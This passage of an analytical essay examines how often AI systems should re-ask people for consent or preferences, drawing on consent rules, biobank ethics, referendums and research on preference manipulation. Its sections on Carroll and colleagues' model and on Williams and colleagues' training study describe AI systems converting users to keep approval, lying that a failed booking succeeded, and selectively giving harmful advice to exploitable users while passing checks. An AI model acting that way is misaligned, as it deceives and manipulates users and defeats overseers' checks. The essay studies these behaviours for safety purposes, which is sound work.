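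Many people's answers vary, as the kidney experiments showed, but much less on easy questions than on close ones. If people who normally refuse say yes 1% of the time, 12 requests would produce a yes from only 11% of them. Repeated asking is therefore most misleading on close questions, which are also the ones people might have good reason to reconsider.

Asking again can be pressure even when the system doesn't favor a particular answer. Suppose Alice has a rule against burgers, and her assistant, which gains nothing if she eats one, asks each night whether she wants to keep the rule. A single "no" deletes it for good. If she has an independent 10% chance of saying "no" each night, the rule has a 72% chance of being deleted within 12 nights. A developer could build such a system by accident, by having it ask about rules in force but never about rules users have dropped.

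Letting a yes expire helps, but only if it doesn't last much longer than a no. Let *p* be the probability of a yes each time the system asks, *Y* the time a yes lasts before the next request, and *N* the time a no lasts. Over the long run, the share of time that the system has the person's permission is:

pY / (pY + (1 − p)N)

If a yes lasts 24 months before the system asks again and a no lasts four, someone who agrees to 10% of requests will have permission in force 40% of the time. When both last six months, as the CNIL recommends for cookies, the figure is 10%. The share of time permission is in force matches the share of requests accepted only when a yes and a no last equally long.

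The Digital Omnibus proposal treats a yes and a no differently. Taylor Wessing explains that a website couldn't ask again after a yes for as long as it could lawfully rely on that consent, which might be years, but would have to wait only six months after a no. The formula leaves out people who withdraw their consent early, and making withdrawal easy would reduce the bias.

### What repeated prompts do to people

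The calculation assumes that people don't mind being asked. But repeated requests may make them more likely to give in, or annoy them so much that they refuse more firmly.

In an experiment on manipulative design, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021, *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*) offered Americans a data protection service of doubtful value. When people could simply accept or decline, 11% accepted. In a mild version, the first screen recommended accepting, and people who tried to decline saw further screens encouraging them to reconsider; 26% accepted. An aggressive version added more screens and made people wait before they could continue, and 42% accepted.

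The aggressive version also made people angrier, while the mild one caused little backlash. So a company that watches only for complaints could miss the effect of gentle repetition.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking again. Both versions combined it with loaded wording and extra effort, and all the screens appeared within one sitting. A polite request repeated after four months may have a much smaller effect. To measure it, researchers would have to give some people a neutral request once and others the same request several times over a year, then ask those who agreed whether they stood by their decision. People who had learned something in the meantime would probably say yes, unlike those who had only wanted the requests to stop.

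Phone software already limits this kind of repetition. Since Android 11, released in 2020, the system stops showing an app's request for a permission after a person has denied it twice, though they can still grant it in the settings. Android also removes sensitive permissions from apps that people haven't opened for a few months, so those apps must ask again. Neither rule requires the person to remember anything.

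### Letting people choose how often to be asked

Medical researchers have argued about repeated consent for longer than AI developers have. A biobank stores donors' blood samples and health data, and scientists may use them decades later in studies nobody had thought of when the donors joined. There are three main ways to handle consent for these later studies.

Under *broad consent*, participants agree once to a general range of future research, an ethics committee reviews each study, and participants can leave at any time. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people this way between 2006 and 2010.

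Dynamic consent gives donors a website or app where they can follow new studies, decide about them and change earlier decisions. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2015) present it in *Dynamic consent* as a way to keep people informed and in control as research changes.

*Meta consent*, which Ploug and Holm proposed in 2015, lets people choose in advance how they want to give or refuse consent. A donor could ask to be consulted every time a company wants to use her genetic data, give broad consent for university research that uses her blood pressure data, and refuse all other uses.

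Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013), in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, argue that the frequent contact in dynamic consent could lead donors to expect medical benefits for themselves, and that dynamic consent shifts ethical review onto individuals. Ploug and Holm were concerned about what they called routinisation. In a large survey, they found evidence that people had come to give consent on the internet out of habit. If donors do the same with research requests, asking about each study gives them less control than it appears to.

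Defenders of dynamic consent reply that it needn't mean constant requests, because the same website can offer broad consent to people who prefer it. That answers the fatigue objection, but it also makes dynamic consent very similar to meta consent.

The choice of consent model may not affect how many people join. In *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research*, Sanderson, Brothers and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 13,000 American patients to read about one of three imaginary biobanks. One let donors choose which kinds of research to allow, and the other two used broad consent. 66% of patients were willing to take part, with no difference between the three biobanks. However, only 16% of those invited to the survey completed it, and none of them received years of consent requests.

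If a biobank wants to use samples from its 10,000 existing donors in a new study, 90% might support the study and 10% might object. If the biobank asks everyone, 60% reply, and silence counts as a no, it can use 5,400 samples and leaves out 3,600 from people who would have agreed. If it relies on the broad consent donors gave when they joined, it can use all 10,000, including 1,000 from people who would object if they knew. Which error is worse depends on the study. Most people would mind research on blood pressure less than research on inherited mental illness.

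Meta consent lets donors choose between those errors, and it would suit an AI assistant well. When Alice sets up her assistant, she could tell it to ask every time before sharing medical records, once a year about her food rule, and never about aeroplane seats. Her choices would also work like a browser signal, a single answer that many separate systems must follow.

People may not choose well how often to be asked, as Yan's experiment with permission rules suggests, and their choice can go out of date. A long interval between requests is harmless for aeroplane seat preferences, but an assistant that shares medical records should show users their settings again at least when their health or the recipients change.

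### Voting again on Europe

Governments have also asked voters a question twice. After Danish and Irish voters rejected three European treaties between them, by small or moderate margins, their governments held a second referendum on each within 16 months.

| Treaty | First vote | Second vote | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht (Denmark) | June 1992: 49.3% yes, 83.1% turnout | May 1993: 56.7% yes, 86.5% turnout | Denmark could stay out of the single currency, common defence, parts of justice policy and EU citizenship |
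| Nice (Ireland) | June 2001: 46.1% yes, 34.8% turnout | October 2002: 62.9% yes, 49.5% turnout | A declaration on Irish neutrality and a constitutional ban on joining a common EU defence |
| Lisbon (Ireland) | June 2008: 46.6% yes, 53.1% turnout | October 2009: 67.1% yes, 59.0% turnout | Guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion, and a promise that every country would keep its European commissioner |

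Critics see these votes as pressure because the government held another vote after each no, but nobody planned one in case of a yes. Voters also knew that other countries wanted to go ahead, so a second no might have left theirs isolated. If a country were so evenly divided that each vote was a coin toss, a government that could hold a second vote after a no would have a 75% chance of getting a yes.

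Chance is a poor explanation for these results, though. The second votes weren't close, and in Ireland support rose by 17 to 21 percentage points. Turnout also rose every time, despite any fatigue the extra vote caused.

The two Irish reversals happened differently. On the Nice treaty, the no side received about 529,000 votes the first time and 535,000 the second, while the yes side doubled from about 453,000 to 906,000. The simplest explanation is that most of the original opponents voted no again, and people who had stayed at home for the first vote decided the second. If so, the second vote measured public opinion better than the first, in which only about a third of the electorate had voted. On the Lisbon treaty, the no vote fell by about 268,000, so many opponents must have changed sides or stayed at home.

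Defenders of the second votes point to the new terms. Denmark has the best case, because its exceptions covered major parts of the treaty and it later treated them as separate questions. The later votes don't look like the work of a government that simply repeated questions until it got a yes. Danes rejected joining the euro in 2000 and changing the justice exception in 2015, then voted to end the defence exception in 2022.

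The Irish case is weaker. Neither treaty's text changed before the second vote, and the declarations on neutrality mostly confirmed what supporters had already said. Still, if people had voted no because they feared conscription into a European army, a formal assurance answered their objection. The promise about commissioners was a more concrete change. Ireland also entered a severe financial crisis between the two Lisbon votes. The crisis may have really changed people's minds about how much they needed Europe, but it could also have made them afraid to vote no.

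So the Danish vote looks mostly like a new question, while both readings fit Ireland. A longer gap would have made the second reading more convincing. Irish voters, for example, rejected divorce by a wide margin in 1986 and narrowly accepted it in 1995. Nine years is long enough for a society to change and for many children to reach voting age.

### What a fair rule needs

Under a fair rule, a no prevents further requests for as long as a yes would, such as a year. Refusing should also take no more effort than agreeing, and apply just as widely. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) call on platforms to present feeds with and without profiling equally, and to stop profiling people who choose the feed without it. PPC Land reports that the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, requires a no to cover all of a person's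 devices if a yes would.

People must be able to withdraw a yes at any time, because otherwise it would commit them to something they no longer want. They should also be free to reverse a no whenever they like, since the limit on asking again applies only to the system's requests.

A system needs to wait before asking again, even if it treats yes and no equally. One that asks every morning and respects each answer until the next day treats both answers the same, but it would still wear people down. The interval formula gives a starting point for how long to wait, with longer waits for stable preferences and for questions people find unpleasant.

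One critic of the CNIL's six-month rule told AdExchanger that a single waiting period won't suit every service. He compared a newspaper that people read several times a day with a recipe site they visit only at Thanksgiving. Someone who refuses consent can read the newspaper for months without being asked again, but will see the request at every visit to the recipe site because more than six months have passed each time. An AI system could wait for a certain number of uses, as well as months, after a refusal before asking again.

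Chambers' *Internet use* explains that the CNIL treats closing a consent window without answering as making no choice, so websites may ask again. Asking again is reasonable once or twice, since the person may have been busy. But if someone dismisses the same question five times, a system should treat that as a refusal, because otherwise the most patient people would get the most requests.

A system may ask again before the waiting period ends if something material has changed, just as a new purpose cancels earlier consent. But the party that wants a different answer usually decides what counts as material, and it will be tempted to count almost anything. Even "the same purpose" is open to interpretation, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* points out about the Omnibus proposal.

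A better test is whether the change bears on the person's reason for refusing. Suppose a user won't let a developer train its models on her conversations because employees might read them. If the developer stops all human review, it can fairly ask her again and should tell her what has changed. A friendlier explanation of the old policy isn't a reason to ask again. The developer can apply this test only if it knows why she refused, so it could give her the option to explain. It shouldn't require an explanation, because that would make refusing harder than agreeing.

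Suppose a user refuses to let a coding agent delete a folder. If the agent then needs to delete a second folder, that is a new question, and the agent should ask it. But asking to empty the first folder repeats the question the user already answered. The agent shouldn't ask it unless it has learned something the user didn't know when they refused, such as that the disk is full and the job can't finish.

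## Does frequent consultation prevent manipulation or help it?

A waiting period stops a system from wearing people down with questions, but the system can still change what people want between questions. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of Alice's story, developers train her assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns in training that soothing her health worries raises her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she goes back to fast food and is content. Alice might have been horrified by this when she made the rule, but if anyone asks her now whether the assistant serves her well, she sincerely says yes.

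*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term *preference laundering* for cases where a system's own objectives become part of what its users want. This can happen without manipulation in the strict sense, which *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. An *influence incentive*, meaning that the system's objective rewards it for changing what people want, is enough for Alice's assistant to do this without a secret plan.

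### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In most models of AI decision-making, a person has one fixed reward function, which scores each of the system's actions by how much the person favours it. In Carroll and colleagues' model, that function can change, because the system's actions can alter the person's preferences, beliefs or emotions as well as the outside world.

In their simplest example, a system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes them, so he scores the first exposure at −100 and doing nothing at 0. But exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original view.

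Suppose a developer scores the system by whatever Bob thinks at each step. Showing him conspiracy theories at every one of *H* steps then earns:

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

The system loses 100 over one step, breaks even over two, gains 100 over three and gains 800 over ten. For any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

The developer could instead score every step by what Bob wanted at the start. If the developer learns his preferences before the conversion, the system leaves him alone. But if the developer learns them afterwards, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him converted, and to convert him again if he returns to his old view. This is *lock-in*, in which the system acts to preserve an earlier preference. Carroll and colleagues also give a more ordinary example, in which a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie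 wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns when he might otherwise have begun to question them.

An assistant scored by a person's initial preferences can also change that person. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the assistant motivates him to become one. Life as a poet makes him miserable and he no longer wants it, but the assistant keeps him writing because the earlier Derek would have approved.

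Scoring a system by a person's current approval can also lead it to influence them even though they prefer to be left alone, both before and after being influenced. Suppose a person gives the system 5 points for leaving them alone and 0 for influencing them. Once influenced, they give 25 points for being left alone and 20 for more influence. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15 points, but influencing them every time earns 0 + 20 + 20 = 40, because they score both actions higher once influenced.

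### What asking Bob again would add

Regular consultation lets a developer replace old preferences with new ones, but Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining may not be enough to prevent lock-in, since a person who is locked in may keep saying they want to stay as they are. If a developer consults Bob every month after his conversion, he will ask for conspiracy theories each time. The preference model already matches what he now wants, so consulting him more often would not make it more current.

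Asking Bob often can still record his preferences before they change. Suppose he objects in the first month of the year and approves in the other eleven. A developer that asks monthly records one objection and eleven approvals, while one that asks at the end of each quarter records four approvals and misses the objection.

But frequent consultation does little to protect Bob unless his objection can stop the system. If the monthly developer stops at his first objection, the conversion goes no further. If it instead adds up his twelve ratings, it gets −100 + 1,100 = 1,000, and the conversion looks like a success. Where the system also trains on his answers, each extra question gives it more data on what wins his approval.

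### How far ahead the system plans

The *planning horizon* is how far into the future a system counts results when it chooses an action. It is separate from the consultation interval, so asking more often doesn't shorten the horizon. An assistant could ask its user a question every day and still choose actions that maximise approval over the next year.

Some researchers recommend short horizons to avoid giving an AI system an incentive to influence people, while others have found that longer horizons can remove that incentive. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two by distinguishing three effects.

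First, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes 20 conversations, a system that trains on sequences of 10 can't learn to do it.

A longer horizon also gives the system more time to benefit from influencing someone, as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which the system can permanently change a person. With a long enough horizon, a system scored by current approval will make the change if its long-run average score afterward would be higher than the best it could get without the change.

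The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a system with a longer horizon can take into account the later losses that influence causes. Suppose a misleading headline gets 10 clicks today, but the disappointed reader then clicks only twice a day, while honest headlines get five clicks every day. Clickbait gets more clicks over one day (10 versus 5) but fewer over three days (14 versus 15). A system that plans only one day ahead will choose clickbait, even if it replans every morning. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

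No horizon length is safe in general. Carroll and colleagues describe a video service that lengthens its horizon to get rid of clickbait, but the longer horizon lets its system discover how to make viewers addicted. If the service shortens the horizon again, the clickbait may return.

### Eight ways to score a system

Since adjusting the horizon can't solve the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that specify whose judgment should count when a person changes. In the table, Bob starts with his original view unless otherwise noted.

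| Whose judgment sets the score | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | The system converts him | It rewards turning people into easier judges |
| Bob's at the end | The system converts him | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | The system leaves him alone, or keeps him converted if he started that way | Lock-in |
| Bob's as it would have developed without the system | The system leaves him alone | The system can still push Derek into poetry |
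| Bob's at each step, but the system may not alter how his views develop | The system leaves him alone | Doing nothing may be the only option |
| Bob's now, counting only the next step | The system leaves him alone, or keeps him converted if he started that way | Clickbait |
| That of one version of Bob, chosen by the developer | It depends on the version | Someone has to know which version is right |
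| Every version of Bob's, and none may prefer having no system | The system leaves him alone | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Standard training on human feedback partly resembles the second objective, because people judge a response after reading it, by which time it may have persuaded or flattered them.

The last objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits influence if every version of the person would accept it over having no system, and then picks an option that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. That protects Bob, but it can also rule out help that many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues keep the mathematics of Bob's case and change the story to an AI personal trainer. A tired person would rather not be nudged, but the nudges give them energy, and then they want more. An objective based only on the scores can't treat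 the trainer and the conspiracy theories differently, so someone has to judge which changes are legitimate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences can't be the target for a broad assistant, because they change over time and with context. They propose that the assistant instead follow standards for what a good assistant does, negotiated by the people affected. One such standard might forbid an assistant to win approval by changing its user's views. That standard would protect Bob whatever he later said, though people would still have to decide whether the trainer had broken it.

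### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn to exploit people who rate them. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each rating counts as a consultation here because it was used to train the model.

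Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already had safety training. When a simulated user wanted to do something harmful and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage it. The model also learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. The model was trained to optimise only one or two turns ahead, so a short horizon didn't prevent this behaviour.

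In another test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users and gave them harmful advice while treating the others properly. Checks on random conversations could easily miss this. A reviewer who reads 100 conversations would see about two with these users, and none 13% of the time. These users' ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the model learned to exploit them from those ratings.

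Safeguards had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some cases. In the booking test, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot. Manipulative models often passed standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

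These results show what training on approval can produce, but they don't measure how often this happens. The researchers chose how the simulated users would reward the model, no real people took part, and the models are now old. However, the same pattern appeared in a second family of models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

### What chatbots do to people's views

Studies of real people show more clearly that flattery wins approval than that it changes minds. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. It also reported three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, described in detail in the 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one.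 On seven-point scales, those who got the sycophantic chatbot were about one point surer that they were in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. A developer that asked these participants which chatbot served them better would have been led to build the sycophantic one.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated a very sycophantic chatbot higher for respect than an objective one, with averages of 4.47 and 3.66. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between chatbots. Some of those changes may have occurred because people answer inconsistently when asked again, since the experiment had no comparison without a chatbot.

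A chatbot that disagrees with people may change more minds than one that agrees with them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 83 people, in which 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that agreed. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The greater danger of agreement may be unwarranted confidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that if an AI system selects evidence that fits a user's existing beliefs, even a perfectly rational user will become more certain without getting closer to the truth. Such a user might give the same confident answer at every consultation, and a developer could mistake that for a settled preference.

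*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that sycophancy pushes people to extremes. In the study, 1,500 people each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much to give away. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI system or didn't, and then decided. The AI system was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet the chats narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

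A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less than the ordinary chatbot did, but it didn't push them further apart than having no chat. Users also found it less useful. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn from the information in the advice and discount the flattery. In tasks with right answers, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. Its influence was often for the better, but each person made these decisions within a single study, so the results don't show what a year of advice does to someone's values.

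Two other studies followed people for longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to shift their judgment, and four with a neutral one. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and later to 4.7. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot didn't change significantly.

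The persuasive chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out as the explanation for the shift. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers infer that they hadn't noticed the persuasion. Asking them directly whether they had noticed it would have been a better test. But anyone who consulted them two weeks later would have recorded the new judgments as the participants' own.

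Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied ordinary conversations in which ChatGPT was not instructed to persuade. In collaboration with OpenAI, they randomly assigned people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, the 981 people in the analysis said whether they would choose to talk to an AI system about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose to talk to a human.

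| Daily conversations | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Some of this change is probably learning. In shorter experiments by the same researchers, people who talked to an AI system for five minutes found its emotional support better than they had expected. But people's preferences also shifted further towards AI when ChatGPT more often validated their feelings or expressed affection, and a developer could increase both to keep users coming back. The answers don't show which explanation applies to which person, and they measure what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to.

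These persuasive effects may grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that models become about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive with each tenfold increase in training compute. Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring arguments to the individual makes them more persuasive. Some studies find a gain of about 3 points, while others find little or none.

### How small steps add up

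A developer might watch for such changes by setting an alarm. Suppose an assistant asks its user every month to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing she is to let it spend money without checking with her. The alarm alerts the developer's staff if her answer moves by more than 5 points. The assistant makes her slightly more willing each month.

| Month | Answer | Change since the last answer | Change since the first answer |
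|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | | |
| 1 | 42 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 46 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 64 | 2 | 24 |

If the alarm compares each answer with the previous one, it never sounds, even though she moves 24 points in a year, from mostly unwilling to mostly willing. If it compares each answer with the first, it sounds in month three.

An alarm that compares each answer only with the last one works less well when people are asked more often. With weekly questions, each change would be about half a point, too small to trigger the alarm. With quarterly questions, the first change would be 6 points, which would trigger it. A developer that consults people frequently and looks only at the latest change can therefore miss a shift that it would have noticed by asking less often.

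Measuring from the first answer can also mislead, because if that answer was unusual, every later comparison is off. Suppose each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Two single answers will then differ by more than 5 points about 24% of the time, even if the person hasn't changed. Comparing the average of four early answers with the average of four recent ones cuts this to about 2%, as long as the errors are independent, but averaging takes longer to detect a real change.

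The alarm also doesn't show why she changed. She may have found over the year that the assistant spends her money sensibly. The staff should therefore find out her reasons rather than have the assistant steer her back to 40, which would be lock-in.

### Safeguards

*A fixed baseline* is a record of what someone wanted before the system could influence them, which the developer keeps even after updating the preference model. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a related principle called bounded influence, which limits how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. The shift is measured against how those preferences would have developed under a reference policy, such as minimal intervention. This is better than comparing people with their first answers because it allows for changes they would have made anyway, but it is harder because nobody can observe how a particular person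 would have developed under the reference policy. The drift example shows why a baseline should help in principle, but it is a calculation and does not test whether one helps in practice. A baseline recorded too late would protect the wrong preference, for example if someone first consulted Bob after his conversion.

A comparison group can show roughly how people would have developed without the system. Suppose many users answer the monthly question, and their average rises by 24 points in a year, while the average in a similar group without the assistant rises by 18. The assistant then accounts for about 6 points of the rise, and the gap between the groups doesn't pass 5 points until month 11.

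Researchers have tried to measure influence by comparing groups with different exposure to AI. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group with no chat. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who had personal conversations moved about 13 points further towards AI than those who had non-personal ones. But both groups used ChatGPT every day, so the comparison would miss any effect they shared. People who have never used a chatbot are also getting harder to find and may differ from everyone else. A developer could instead choose users at random to receive a new version a few months late.

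*A separate asker* is a person or system, other than the one under review, that writes the question, chooses when to ask it and records the answer. Using one would stop an assistant from asking Alice about her diet just after telling her not to worry about her health. It wouldn't undo earlier influence, though. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, a neutral asker would also have recorded the shifted judgments. And if the answers still determine the assistant's score, the assistant has an incentive to influence them no matter who asks the questions.

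The closest test in these studies is Williams and colleagues' use of a second language model to filter training data. This model was separate from the one being trained, but it judged conversations and didn't consult users. The results were mixed, and they suggest that a system can learn to get round an independent check if it keeps training against that check.

The safeguards work better together. A baseline shows that someone has changed, a comparison group shows whether people with the system are changing more than others, and an asker other than the assistant can find out why. The asker could also remind people of their earlier answer and their reason for it. For example, the asker might say to Alice, "In March you wanted help refusing fast food because of your health. What has changed since then?" She could say that her doctor is pleased with her latest results, or she might realise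 that the only thing that has changed is how often her assistant tells her not to worry.

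## How often should the public be asked about a widely used model's rules?

Alice's food rule applies only to Alice, but her assistant also follows rules that its developer wrote for everyone, such as how bluntly to talk about weight or when to suggest seeing a doctor. A few developers have begun asking the public about these rules, though rarely more than once about the same thing.

### What developers have asked so far

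In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched US adults in age, gender, income and geography (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants voted on proposed rules or added their own using Polis, software for large online discussions. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained a model on the resulting rules. The model was less biased than a comparison model on nine social dimensions and performed its tasks equally well.

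This was a research model, and the effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. Nobody appears to have asked a new sample about the same rules since. A repeat would need some new questions, because people asked about a chatbot in 2023 had little reason to say whether it should spend their money or delete their files.

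OpenAI's rules for its models are in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

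OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. But it didn't show the proposals to the participants, and it acknowledges that it may have misread them. A person who ranks a frank answer above a cautious one might want more frankness everywhere or only on that subject. The most useful second consultation would therefore have asked the same people, within weeks, whether the new wording was what they wanted.

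OpenAI describes the work as a first iteration. It was already running pilot studies of about the same size in February 2025, but it doesn't appear to have repeated the August prompts with new people. Anyone could repeat them, because the company published its data. They would also have to use the same ranking model, or a change in the 80% figure might come from the model rather than the public.

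The Collective Intelligence Project holds a round of public dialogues every other month. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Most questions change with the topic, and the eighth round was about sharing the wealth that AI creates. But the organisation also tracks trust in AI and has promised results on its trust questions across all the rounds. These questions are the closest example here of asking a public the same thing repeatedly. However, they concern life with AI in general, and no developer has to change a rule because of the answers.

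Anthropic has consulted people in other ways in 2026. In March, it published a study of what nearly 81,000 Claude users hope and fear from AI, and its *Societal Impacts* page says the team's findings feed into changes to Claude's behaviour. The company invited its own users to take part, so even a sample that large can't represent the public. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and plans to talk to a broader range of people. Neither exercise asked a cross-section of the public to judge particular rules.

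In September, Microsoft opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its own models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). People can object before the rules take effect, but an open consultation collects views only from those who choose to respond, and few people without a professional interest will read 37 pages.

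### The rules change more often than anyone asks

| Developer | Published versions of its rules | Consultations on them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023, replaced in January 2026 | About 1,000 Americans in 2023; invited experts for the 2026 version |
| OpenAI | First version in May 2024; later ones include February and October 2025 | Pilot studies by February 2025; rankings from about 1,000 people, reported in August 2025 |
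| Microsoft | Draft in September 2026 | Open consultation on the draft |

The revisions differ in size. Anthropic's first constitution was a list of principles drawn from sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights, and the company replaced it with a long document that explains its reasoning. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank 17 outside commenters by name, including philosophers, AI researchers and a bishop. Several Claude models also gave feedback. OpenAI has a process for changing individual elements of its Spec without changing the rest.

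Both companies decide for themselves when to revise their rules. A change in what the public wants could go unnoticed for years if nobody was measuring it.

### Attention is a weaker limit for a public

The interval formula gave 10 months for a single traveller. The interval can be much shorter for a public, because a developer can survey a small sample and apply the answer to everyone. If it surveys 1,000 of a model's one million users, the average burden per user is a thousandth of a consultation. The best interval then shrinks by a factor of the square root of 1,000 (about 32), from 10 months to about 10 days.

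Public opinion usually changes more slowly than one person's, because individual changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the variance of its drift is a hundredth of the traveller's, the interval rises back to about three months. Either way, the demand on users' attention doesn't stop a developer from asking several times a year.

Sampling error is a more serious limit. When support for a rule is near 50%, two separate surveys of 1,000 people will differ by more than 4.4 percentage points about one time in 20, even if nobody has changed their mind. If support moves by one point a year, the change will take more than four years to exceed that margin. Detecting a one-point change would require about 19,000 people in each survey. A developer that revises a rule after every round would mostly be responding to sampling error.

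A long series of surveys is better than any single pair because many rounds can reveal a slow trend. This works only if the wording stays the same, but developers have a reason to keep changing it because each new product raises questions that the old ones don't cover. They could ask the same ten or so questions in every round and use the rest of the survey for new topics. Rotating panels would spread the work across more people and limit the effect of repeated questioning on the answers.

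Asking the public often therefore doesn't mean changing the rules often. Political thinkers have argued about how often to reopen basic rules since long before AI models existed.

### Jefferson's 19 years

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation has no right to bind the next. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and eight months. After that, most adults would be living under laws they had never had a chance to accept. He rounded the period up to 19 years and argued that every constitution and law should then expire, and that enforcing one any longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

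Jefferson thought the power to repeal laws was no substitute for having them expire, because supporters of repeal have to organise and then overcome factions, bribery and unequal representation, while a law that expires needs a majority to keep it. For much the same reason, giving users the right to correct an assistant doesn't replace asking them.

Jefferson's number depends on how long people live, but his reasoning can be applied to a model's users. If a fifth of them leave each year while the total grows by half, then for every 100 original users, 80 remain after a year among a total of 150, or 53%. The original users become a minority after about 13 months. By Jefferson's principle, a service growing this fast would have to put its rules to its users again roughly every year.

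Signing up to use a model shows little about whether people agree with the rules that govern its behaviour, because most users have never read them. Joining does involve accepting the developer's terms, unlike being born in a country. Madison made a similar point about consent in his February 1790 reply to Jefferson, arguing that people who live under a law without objecting have tacitly consented to it.

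### Madison's objections

Madison made his best-known arguments before that exchange, in *Federalist* 49 and 50, which he published in February 1788 to defend the proposed American constitution. He was answering Jefferson's earlier plan for Virginia, which let any two of the three branches of government call a convention to change the state's constitution or correct breaches of it.

*Federalist* 49 deals with conventions called when a dispute arises. Madison accepted that there should be a way to consult the people on great and extraordinary occasions, but he objected to doing it often. Each appeal would imply that the government was defective, so frequent appeals would deprive the constitution of the respect that comes with age. They would also stir up public passions. And the legislature, whose members were the best known and most numerous, would probably dominate any convention called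 to judge it.

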